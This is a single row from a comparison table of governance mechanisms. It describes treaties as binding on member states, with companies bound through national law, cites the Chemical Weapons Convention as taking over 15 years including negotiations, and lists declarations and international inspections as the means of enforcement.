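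| Treaties | Member states, and companies through national law | Yes, in member states | Over 15 years for the Chemical Weapons Convention, including negotiations | Declarations and international inspections |
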